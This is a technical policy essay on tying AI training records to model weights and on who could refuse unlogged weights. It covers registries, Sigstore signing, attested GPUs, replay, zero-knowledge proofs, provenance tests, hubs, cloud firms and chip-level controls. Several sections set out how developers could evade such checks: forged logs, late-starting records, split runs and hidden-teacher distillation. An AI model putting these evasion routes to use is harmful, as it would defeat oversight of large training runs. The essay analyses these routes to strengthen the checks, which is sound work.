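The closest counterpart to the refusal premise is a proposal for government registries. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) propose making it unlawful for developers to deploy an unregistered model above a certain size, and for buyers to use its services. They wanted the threshold set slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then the leading model. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares commercial buyers to employers, who face penalties if they don't check that a new worker is legally allowed to work in the country.

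Hadfield's registration proposal is an acceptance rule backed by legal penalties, and it would apply beyond public hubs. In the example, private customers would have to check registration too, so the registry would cover 12 of the 20 runs. Hadfield also sees registration as an off-switch, because a government could suspend it and buyers would then have to stop using the model. That might require software to check the registration each time a customer sent the model a request. She leaves open whether a business that downloads weights for its own use should have to check.

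Unlike CT logs, the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors propose would be confidential. Developers would describe their models, data and tests to the government, so only officials could look for errors or omissions. The proposal relies on penalties for incomplete or fraudulent descriptions to keep developers truthful. A later version of the registry idea, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, requires developers to report a model before they deploy it publicly, so a developer that trained a model and never released it would not have to report it.

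*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) applies CT's design directly to models. A publisher signs its model, and details of the signature go into the public log of Sigstore, a project that does the same for open-source software. Users can then check that they have received the same version as everyone else, and publishers can watch for signatures they did not make. The publisher has the same role as the domain owner in CT, so the fit is close, but the log entry shows who published the model, not how it was trained.

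Meiklejohn and colleagues also report low use of optional signing. Hugging Face, the largest model hub, lets publishers sign their uploads, but studies found signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. A Python software repository dropped support for a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a Java software repository, requires signatures on the packages it publishes. The difference between optional and required signing resembles the history of extended-validation certificates before and after Chrome's deadline.

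A log of training records could use existing software. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, lists encryption keys and software modules among the things people already record in CT-style logs. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording individual AI decisions, refers to RFC 9943, a published internet standard for registering signed statements and issuing receipts for them. A training record could be one such statement.

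Two proposals would have developers make entries before training begins. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests putting hashes of the training data in an append-only log at that point, so that nobody can revise the account afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a design published in June 2026, go further. Their developer would first publish the value

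h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(w₀))

on a public ledger. H is a hash function, the specification describes the model and one complete training step, and the two roots are the heads of Merkle trees built over the training data and the starting weights, w₀. The hash fixes all three without revealing them. During the run the developer would add hashes of intermediate results, and an auditor could pick any step and demand proof that it followed the specification.

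In this order, an entry exists before there are any weights to refuse, so the ledger could cover all 20 runs in the example, including the five abandoned ones, if developers made the entries. The ledger would not itself require entries, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues look to regulation and international agreements for that obligation. They have not built the system, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. Until such a system exists, a developer could publish a valid commitment and then train a different model.

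## Tying a true training record to a set of weights

A training record may be for different weights from the ones it accompanies, or it may be for the right weights but misstate how the developer trained them. Including a hash of the weights in the record rules out a mismatch and takes very little computation. Misstatements are much harder to catch, and researchers have tried the best methods for detecting them only on models far smaller than those a logging requirement would cover.

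### What a record has to contain

Most published accounts of training are model cards, which developers write by hand and nobody checks. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a prototype platform that writes the account automatically. For each job it records hashes of the data and the starting model, the training settings, the software environment and the resulting model with its logs. A rule with a computation threshold would need rather more:

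| Field | Contents | What a reader could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Hash of each weights file | Whether the record belongs to this model |
| Starting point | Hash of the starting model, or the random seed behind fresh weights | Whether there was an earlier run |
| Data | Hash of the data, their order, and any models that generated them | Whether the run used the declared data |
| Procedure | Architecture, code, settings, numerical precision | Whether re-running a step gives the same result |
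| Computation | Operations in this run and in all earlier ones | Whether the total crosses the threshold |
| Machines | Number and type of chips, place, dates | Whether those chips could have done the work |
| Signer | Identity and signature | Who answers for the record |

A developer could log hashes of the sensitive fields and show the contents only to an auditor. Some fields can be checked against one another. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. If a record listed those chips and dates but only 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about four-fifths of the chips' capacity would be unexplained. But a careful liar can make all the fields agree, so the record's value depends on the evidence behind it.

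### Signatures

The easiest evidence to produce is a signature over a hash of the weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing.

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including configuration files as well as weights, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a long-term key or with a short-lived certificate of the kind that Sigstore issues.
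3. The user checks the signature, decides whether to trust the signer, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing a model takes little more work than reading its files once, so the method works for models of any size. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key vouched for exactly these files, but it does not show how the model was trained. The format can be extended to cover statements about training, but CoSAI ends every such statement with "as attested by identity A". If A lies about the training data, the signature remains valid, and the remedy is to trust A less in future.

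Signatures are still useful to a log, because a developer that signs a false record cannot later deny making it. This matters most where false records carry penalties, as they would under the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors propose. CoSAI recommends signing the model when training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between.

### Records written by the training platform

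Vandendriessche and colleagues describe a system in which the platform, rather than the developer, writes the training record. The developer submits data, a model and settings through a restricted interface. A worker machine runs the training in a sealed container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the record with the platform's key. Developers cannot run their own code on the worker, because they could use it to falsify the record.

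Writing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and the platform supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow. The researchers acknowledge that the restrictions considerably limit developers' freedom. They did not publish the records in a public log or link successive records, and they leave both to future work.

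The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the platform is from the developer. It could work for a developer that rents machines from a cloud company, but a large developer that owns its data centres and writes its own training code would be both the platform and the party under suspicion.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, add the log and the links between records. A program running beside the training job hashes its inputs and outputs and signs a record with a key generated inside protected hardware. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' records and goes into an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and search-ranking models built on base models of about two billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Training took less than 8% longer. *Atlas* treats developers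 as possible attackers, but it assumes the log's operator is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

### Attested hardware

The protected hardware in Atlas is a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Atlas used the main processor's environment and could offer little attestation of graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the work in training a large model. Newer chips extend the protection to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the arrangement:

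1. The main processor starts a virtual machine in encrypted memory and measures the software it loads, which amounts to hashing it.
2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode. The hardware encrypts its connections to the main processor and to other GPUs.
3. Both chips produce signed reports, and the signatures lead back to the manufacturers.
4. A distant verifier checks the two reports together. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after they pass.

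This proves that particular software started on genuine chips. To turn the proof into a training record, the software itself must hash the data, the starting weights and the final weights. AICert, which Vandendriessche and colleagues review, binds the settings, data hashes and output weights together, but only for fine-tuning inside one fixed software container.

Spoczynski and colleagues cite an experiment that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's protected environments with less than 10% overhead. But most protected environments available today are on CPUs, and running a full training job inside one is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). The paper's design keeps the model's state in the protected area, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU and recomputes a random sample of the results.

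Hardware attestation was developed largely to protect customers from the company that hosts their data. With a training log, the party being checked may own the chips and have months of unsupervised access to them. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly been able to extract secrets from Intel's trusted execution environments because of flaws in them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a handful of companies make all the suitable chips, which is a problem if rival states have to trust the result. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

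### Replaying parts of the run

A verifier could also check a record by repeating short stretches of the training. A stretch that starts from a saved state and uses the same data in the same order gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the entire run would be very expensive and would normally produce different weights.

A method called proof of learning used this fact in 2021. The trainer saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) at intervals, recorded the data used between them, and let a verifier re-run some of the intervals. Other researchers later constructed false logs that passed the check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

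In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined a related task, proof of training data, in which the trainer must convince a verifier that particular data produced the weights. They added a statistical test that takes little compute and relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize recent training examples better than older ones. If a checkpoint does not show that pattern for the data the record says it just processed, the record is suspect.

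Replay shows that a record is faithful, meaning that each sampled step leads where the trainer claims. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must also know that the record is unique, since a forger might find another history that ends at the same weights. They suggest requiring records to follow rules that real training satisfies and a made-up history probably would not. For example, the rules could require the trainer to use the data in a verifiably random order and successive checkpoints to improve at the normal rate for models of that size.

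Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, make forgery harder by fixing the record while training is under way:

1. The trainer posts a full description of the planned run to an append-only ledger before starting.
2. During the run, the trainer saves the state at the start and end of each short segment. After every pass through the data, it posts the head of a Merkle tree built over these states.
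3. A random value that did not exist when the trainer posted the tree head selects some of the segments.
4. The verifier re-runs those segments and compares the results with the saved ones.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>

If a tenth of the run is false, 44 checks catch it 99% of the time. If a hundredth is false, the same detection rate takes 459 checks. The number of checks depends on the share that is false, not on the length of the run, so the method suits very long runs. It is poor at catching a small change in a few segments.

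Nguyen and colleagues tested models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and their system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Each replay check took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification process took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trained its own model to compare statistics. The verifier could not use those statistics to distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones when the forger reused genuine measurements, so it had to rely on replay to catch them.

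The largest demonstration, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), used models of up to 2.02 billion parameters. At every update, its software adds a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights to a signed chain, and it replays about 1% of the updates while training continues. This increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The measurements covered 100 million tokens (word fragments) on two GPUs, a small fraction of what developers use to train even a modest language model. The system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model. Choi's statistical test could not do so reliably, because a model can memorize the declared data as expected and still learn from other data.

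Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the complete starting state of the run. They also assume that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the chain, although it runs on the trainer's machine and only deliberately obscured code protects it. They call this an engineering assumption. It seems a weak basis for a rule that the largest developers would have reason to evade.

Replaying frontier training runs would also need a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights at every step for just 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. A trainer can save less often, but the verifier must then re-run longer stretches. *OVIG* (2026), another replay design, makes the interval between saves configurable.

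Whoever replays the training also has to see the weights and data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing the sampled parts inside attested hardware, so that the weights never leave it. Scher and Thiergart propose replaying the training in a data centre that both sides trust. They also describe chips that would occasionally save signed snapshots of their own memory, which the verifier could compare with the developer's account. They think this could be ready in one to five years.

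### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the inputs. For training, the developer would commit to the data and starting weights, translate each update into equations and produce a proof that the equations hold. The auditor could check the proof quickly without seeing the data or weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

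Producing the proofs is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. According to Liu and Sharma, zkDL takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. The largest model for which anyone has proved a training step has 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove that step, which used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

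Liang and colleagues also reach 13 billion parameters, with 131 seconds of proving time for the main operations, but their proof covers a model's test scores rather than its training. The developer commits to finished weights, the auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The computation required therefore does not depend on the length of training, and a model from a secret run could pass just as easily as one from a logged run.

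Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining zero-knowledge proofs with sampling. The auditor would pick a step, the developer would re-run it on ordinary GPUs, and the proof would cover only randomly chosen entries of the results. If at least 1% of all entries were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss every error with a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Each proof would also update a running count of operations, so a developer could not exceed its declared maximum unnoticed.

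The paper estimates an overhead of 2–10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, but reports no measurement. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the models a rule would target involve at least one of these. The paper describes its riskiest milestone as proving backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust each weight) for more than a million parameters, and states that nobody has demonstrated this. That claim presumably applies only to the rounded arithmetic that GPUs perform, since the paper also cites zkDL, which proved training for larger models in a simplified arithmetic.

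This design still needs an outside observer, because the developer could otherwise commit to a consistent set of numbers for a computation that never took place. The researchers therefore propose that an auditor install devices that hash the traffic between the developer's machines.

### When the weights change

All these methods attach a record to one exact set of weights, so the record no longer matches once someone fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model. Converting the model to another file format also breaks the match, even if every weight stays the same, because it changes the file's bytes and therefore its hash.

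Parent records would repair this. Suppose a developer logs a base model, B. Two companies fine-tune it to make F and G, someone merges those into M, and someone else quantises M to make Q:

```
B ──> F ──┐
│         ├──> M ──> Q
└───> G ──┘
```

The record for Q contains the hash of Q, the operation performed and the hash of M's record. M's record contains the hashes of the records for F and G, which both lead to B. A gatekeeper that receives Q can follow the links back to B, much as a browser follows signatures back to a root certificate. Since each hash covers the whole parent record, nobody can swap in a different parent later. The gatekeeper can also add up the computation, counting B only once. CoSAI calls this signature chaining, and Atlas already builds such chains.

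Some links are easy to check. Quantisation and conversion usually give identical results if repeated with the same software, so anyone who has M can make Q again and compare the hashes. The same is true of merging by simple averaging. Fine-tuning is harder to check because the new weights depend on a training run, so a verifier would need attestation or replay to confirm the link.

A chain is complete only if every ancestor has a record. CoSAI notes that some suppliers provide only a basic signature, and recommends that users then rely on partial checks. That is sensible for ordinary software security, but if a gatekeeper accepts chains with missing records, a developer can leave out the run it wants to hide.

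### What a convincing record can leave out

A developer could train a model without logging anything and write the record afterwards. A signature would not reveal this, and a log receipt shows only that the record existed by a certain date. A platform or attested machine would prevent it by writing the record during the job. Replaying parts of the run might not expose the forgery, since forged logs have passed proof of learning. Forgery becomes much harder if the developer has to make entries throughout the run and the verifier picks which segments to replay only after each entry. A run that supposedly lasted 90 days should then have entries spread over 90 days.

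The record may instead be genuine but begin too late. If a developer secretly trains a large model, fine-tunes it and logs only the fine-tuning, every sampled step will replay correctly even though the log omits the training that produced the starting weights. Atlas or an attested job would hash those weights, and the gatekeeper would find no record for that hash. For replay and zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier must require that the starting weights either have a record or come from a published random seed. Otherwise a developer could present trained weights as newly initialized and reset the count of operations to zero.

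A developer could evade a computation threshold by splitting a run. Suppose a rule covers runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Three runs of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, each starting where the last one ended, would all fall below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act formally addresses this by applying its threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to a model's cumulative training, but as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note, the Act relies on developers to report the figure. A log could enforce a cumulative threshold only if small runs had records too. A hub cannot tell from a file how much computation went into it, so it would have to ask for a parent chain even when the developer says the model is exempt. Attestation or replay could then confirm the starting weights of each part.

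A hidden teacher is the most difficult case. A developer could train a large model in secret and then train a smaller one on its answers, which need not show where they came from. The smaller model's record could pass every check described above. The hash of the data would match, replay would reproduce each step, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would succeed, because the developer did train the smaller model on those answers.

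The rule would therefore need evidence about the data as well as the training. Attested hardware could run the teacher and sign each batch of answers together with the hash of the teacher's weights. That would work for developers who admit to having a teacher. The others could use Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design to prove that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of their data. But the classifier would have to recognise machine-written text reliably, and a developer could still attribute the text to a different model it had logged.

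### Testing whether one model descends from another

Investigators can also look for signs of an undeclared parent in the finished models. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report results for 176 language models in 16 families. They first applied an existing statistical test that compares two models' outputs. It found 146 of 160 true parent–child pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

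That test shows that two models are related but not which came first. Li and colleagues work out the direction from the weights, using a third model from the same family as a helper. Fine-tuning the same parent on different tasks tends to move its weights in unrelated directions, so the angle between two children, measured from the parent, is nearly a right angle. The angle between the parent and one child is narrower when measured from the other child, because reaching either model involves undoing that other child's fine-tuning. Picking the model with the wider angle as the parent was right 95.3% of the time with one helper and 99.4% with all the available ones.

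The method also correctly ordered the successive fine-tuning runs in all five of the researchers' own sequences, which is relevant to split runs. Quantisation to 8-bit numbers hardly affected it. With merged models, it usually recognised the merge as a descendant of the family's base but could not identify the models that went into it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a test for that, which returns a set of likely ancestors. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the set had 96% coverage and contained 2.1 models on average.

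Comparing weights in this way does not work for distillation, since a student's weights need not resemble its teacher's. Investigators have to compare behaviour instead. *Stemma* (2026) includes distilled models in its benchmark of 98 related and 672 unrelated model pairs. It measures how many of the related pairs a test finds when the test may wrongly flag only 1% of unrelated pairs as related.

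A log could make some of these tests stronger. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether another model descends from it. Later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so a descendant's behaviour should correlate with that order, while an unrelated model's should not. Because the order is random, the test can set a firm limit on false positives. The developer of the suspected parent has to know the order, and a training record could preserve it in a form that nobody can change later.

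Investigators can't compare a released model with a secret parent because they have no copy of the parent. They may still detect the parent if the developer releases two of its descendants. If both training records list a fresh random start but the models test as closely related, at least one record is probably false. This check doesn't work if the developer releases only one descendant.

The error rates are also too high for a hub to refuse uploads automatically. If it compared each upload with 10,000 logged models, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,400 would give about four false alarms per upload. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single error. A positive result would be a reason to demand replay or an attested record. Li and colleagues relied on publishers' declarations on Hugging Face for the true family relationships, and they did not test models whose developers had altered the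 weights to hide their origin.

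## Who could refuse weights without a log receipt

Browser makers are well placed to refuse certificates that lack a log receipt, because their software receives every certificate their users rely on, checking a receipt takes almost no time, and a few companies make nearly all browsers. No company is in a similar position for model weights. Developers deliver models through hubs, rented machines, apps and private contracts, and the companies involved differ in what they can inspect and what they would lose by refusing a model.

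| Gatekeeper | What it can inspect | Concentration | Cost of refusing | Who could require it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model hub | The files and the uploader's account | One hub is far larger than the rest | Lost uploads, disputes | Governments, owners, large customers |
| Inference host | The files, if it loads them itself | Many companies | Customers go elsewhere | Governments, large customers |
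| Cloud company | Chips, power and traffic, but rarely the weights | Three companies have over half the market | Customers lose privacy | Governments |
| App store | The app, and any weights inside it | Two stores serve most phones outside China | Delays, complaints | Governments |
| Government buyer | Whatever the contract makes the supplier show | One large buyer per country | It may lose the best model | Legislature or executive |
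| Chip maker | Work that passes through its chips, if it builds in the means | A handful of companies | New hardware, distrustful buyers | States that control production |

### What model hubs check now

Hugging Face would matter most among the hubs. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chip designer NVIDIA agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

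Hugging Face's present checks mainly look for harmful code and leaked passwords. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, a scanner examines every file when someone changes a repository, the folder that holds a model. If a file seems unsafe, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. These warnings can come too late. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories in November and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. A check at upload would avoid this problem only if it worked before the first download.

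Publishers can also sign their changes, but few do. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* lists three possible results: verified, unverified and no signature. The security features listed in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* do not include checking signatures in the OpenSSF format.

Google's hub, Kaggle, has gone further, at least in a trial. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed each model during upload using the publisher's Kaggle identity, recorded the signing in Sigstore's public log, and showed users the result. Publishers kept their usual tools, much as website owners did when certificate authorities began adding log receipts for them. Signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, carry a badge, and NVIDIA provides a command that lists the models with a signed version.

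None of the three hubs appears to reject unsigned models, and a signature would only identify the publisher anyway. CoSAI recommends that hubs verify signatures between upload and download, and says they could reject models that have invalid or incomplete signatures or contain files missing from the signed list.

Hugging Face has been able to refuse models since at least May 2021, when its first terms of service let it remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it had a concern (quoted in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale, 2023). It has used this right unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in October the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. It left similar models up, including some by the same creator, and did not explain why. Its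 content policy bans models designed for attacks, so its staff have to judge what a model is for. Checking a receipt doesn't require that judgement, although someone would still have to decide whether the evidence behind a training record is good enough.

### One upload, step by step

Suppose a small company fine-tunes a logged base model, B, and uploads the result, F, to a hub that applies a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company sends the weights with a signed training record and a proof that the record is in a log.

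1. The hub hashes every file. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests on a machine with 128 virtual processors, this took about a second for Llama-3.1-8B (30 gigabytes) and 32 minutes for Llama-3.1-405B (2.3 terabytes).
2. It compares the hashes with the signed list. The OpenSSF format puts one signature over the whole list, so the hub can also tell if someone has added or removed a file. The format reserves space for further fields, which could hold the training record.
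3. It checks the company's signature and certificate. Sigstore's certificates last only about ten minutes, so the hub uses the time of the log entry to confirm that the company signed before its certificate expired.
4. It confirms that the log is on its list of accepted logs and verifies the log's signature on the tree head. Then it works through the inclusion proof, which takes 20 hashes in a log of a million entries. If the result matches the tree head, the record is in the log.
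5. It confirms that the record names F's hash as the output of the run, and tests the supporting evidence, such as an attestation for the fine-tuning job.
6. The record names B as the parent, so the hub fetches B's record and tests it in the same way. B started from a published random seed, so the chain ends there. B took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the fine-tuning added 10<sup>22</sup>, which puts F over the threshold and makes the full chain compulsory.
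7. If every check succeeds, the hub publishes F. Otherwise it refuses the upload and tells the company which check failed.

Existing software can carry out the first four steps. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training software obtain the certificate itself, and that the certificate and log proof be distributed with the model. Once the hub has hashed the files, verification takes about 6 milliseconds because the hub does not have to contact the log. Steps 5 and 6 are the obstacle, since nobody has yet produced a convincing record for a run as large as B's.

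A hub can be stricter than a browser by requiring proof that an entry is already in the log. Browsers accept a log's promise to add the entry, because a CA cannot keep its customer waiting until it is added. Uploading a large model already takes a while, so a hub can make the uploader wait for proof.

### Hosts that run other people's models

An inference host runs models on its own machines and charges customers for each request. A host that chose and loaded the model itself has the files and can follow the same steps as a hub. But there are many such companies, and the software for running a model is free, so a developer refused by one host can try another or rent a machine.

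Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, so a government could reach most of the rental market through three companies. But these companies usually do not know which weights their customers load. A cloud company can see that a customer has kept 5,000 chips busy for 90 days and may guess that the customer is training something large, but it cannot normally look inside the customer's virtual machine. Customers can encrypt their disks, and newer chips have a confidential mode designed partly to keep the cloud company out.

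The same hardware could let a host check weights without seeing them. The host would rent large clusters only to customers who start an approved program, which would hash the weights as it loaded them and send the host a signed report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system from the company EQTY that works roughly like this. Hardware keys sign a record of the software a machine started with, and a second key signs the data and code the machine loads later. According to the paper, such records don't prevent anyone from running other software, so the host would have to disconnect machines that sent no valid report.

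Older hardware would make this slow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that confidential computing still relies mainly on CPUs and cites measurements in which GPUs outperformed CPUs by a factor of 12 on average.

A cloud company that imposed the condition alone would probably lose customers to its competitors, because privacy is part of what it sells. A government could impose it on all cloud companies at once. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a weaker rule that would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Even a rule that covered every cloud company would miss developers that own their data centres. The three largest cloud companies also train their own models, so each would be checking its own compliance.

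### App stores and large buyers

An app store can inspect weights only if they are inside the app. Models that fit on a phone are usually far too small for their training runs to be covered, though they may be distilled from larger models. Most AI apps send the user's request to a server, and the store never handles that server's weights. The store could require developers to name the model and its log entry, but it could not verify this information unless the server could attest to what it was running. Users could also bypass the store by reaching the same service through a browser.

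App stores refuse AI apps when a government requires it. Shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Apple removed a number of ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store and told their developers that such services needed a licence.

A government that buys AI has more access, because its contracts can require training records and allow inspections, and it can cancel a contract if a record proves false. Federal purchasing already sets conditions on models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A logging condition would be easier to test than either principle. It would also cover models that developers sell privately and never upload to hubs.

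A single government has limited leverage because it accounts for only part of a developer's sales. If the developer with the best model declined to log its training, a defence ministry might well grant an exemption rather than accept a weaker model. Companies could add to the pressure by refusing to run unlogged models on their own machines. CoSAI already recommends that organisations set a policy on whose signed claims they trust and reject models that fail it. Hadfield's proposed penalties for buyers would make such a policy mandatory.

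### Chips that run only approved work

Training or running a large model requires chips, so chip-level refusal would reach even models that no hub or customer receives. The security processor that Aarne and Petrie study could enforce this refusal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would protect both the processor and the AI chip. The processor could let the chip run only particular models, block large training runs that lack authorisation, or shut the chip down when its operating licence expires.

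A chip that loaded only logged weights could not be used for training, because every update produces new, unlogged weights. Permission to train has to be given for the job rather than the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a verifier approves each workload in advance and the chips work only if they receive a valid signature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require several parties to sign before the chips for a frontier run would start. If approval also required a log entry, the log would include abandoned runs, which never reach a hub.

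Chips designed to recognise forbidden work are easier to fool. Baker and colleagues warn that developers may disguise weights and data so the hardware cannot identify them. Advance approval avoids that problem, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. They also describe a cruder limit, installed through the chip's built-in software, that would prevent training on more than 16 GPUs at once.

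Scher and Thiergart estimate that workload approval is two to five years away. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a longer estimate for verification chips, which seems safer for a system that must resist tampering by the chips' owners. Millions of existing chips would also remain in use. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of these chips and recalling some for refitting, while exempting consumer graphics cards. They think enforcement in a few selected data centres would add little, because a developer prepared to break the rules openly could move to other chips. If nearly all new AI chips had the mechanism, even smuggled ones would block forbidden work.

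States that control chip production could require chips to refuse weights without a log receipt, though manufacturers would probably resist. NVIDIA has publicly opposed remote off-switches in its chips, arguing that attackers would exploit them. Foreign buyers might also fear that the state that imposed the rule could disable their machines in a dispute.

Some chips already run only one model. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into silicon and reaches about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. The chip factory could demand a log receipt before production, and it would be well placed to inspect the weights. After production, nobody could withdraw approval by changing the software.

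### Acceptance rules outside the web

Apple applies a rule of this kind to its own Private Cloud Compute servers, announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records a measurement (in effect, a hash) of every release of the server software in a public, append-only log, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, a device obtains an attestation of what each server is running. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

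This shows how a rule could apply to hosted models, whose users see only the answers. A device could ask the server to attest to the hash of its weights as well, and refuse to send anything if that hash was not in a log. But Apple makes the devices, runs the servers and operates the log, so it needed nobody else's agreement. Its rule covers what the servers run, and the log entries do not have to describe how Apple trained its models. A user who wants an unlogged service can open a different app.

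Since 2019, the standard tool for the Go programming language has by default checked each new public package, from any publisher, against a log run by Google. If the package's hash differs from the logged one, the tool refuses the package. If the log has no entry for that version, Google's server fetches the package and adds its hash. Publishers don't have to do anything, so the log covers almost every public package downloaded with the tool's normal settings. Programmers can switch the check off, and companies can exempt private code.

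Go's log has near-complete coverage partly because it records so little. A model hub could immediately set up a similar log for file hashes. It could log every uploaded model without asking the publisher for anything, and users could then confirm that they had all received the same file. However, the hub could not fill in the training record, because the file does not reveal it.

Since August 2023, China has required providers to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment covers training data and the model's answers to test questions. The regulator's public list of approved services had 346 entries at the end of March 2025. A company that builds a product on a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler registration, which resembles a link to a parent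 record.

The Chinese system also covers hosted services that are not distributed through a hub, and app stores help enforce it. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can complete a very large run without filing anything until it wants to launch publicly there. Officials also judge the model's outputs, and outsiders cannot read the files behind the published list. The system therefore gives the state control but leaves the public little to check.

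### Introducing the rule in stages

The first decision is which models to exempt by size. A hub can make a rough estimate of the computation behind a model. For most language models, training takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 405 billion parameters therefore took about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the one with 8 billion about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. To reach 10<sup>25</sup> with 8 billion parameters, a developer would need about 208 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as Meta used. A hub could reasonably assume that nobody had done this and accept small files without a record.

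That exemption would spare most small developers, but its formula leaves out the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computation. It also leaves out large models used to train smaller ones. Meta has said it used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, so under a strict binding premise even the 8-billion-parameter model's record would have to list a covered run.

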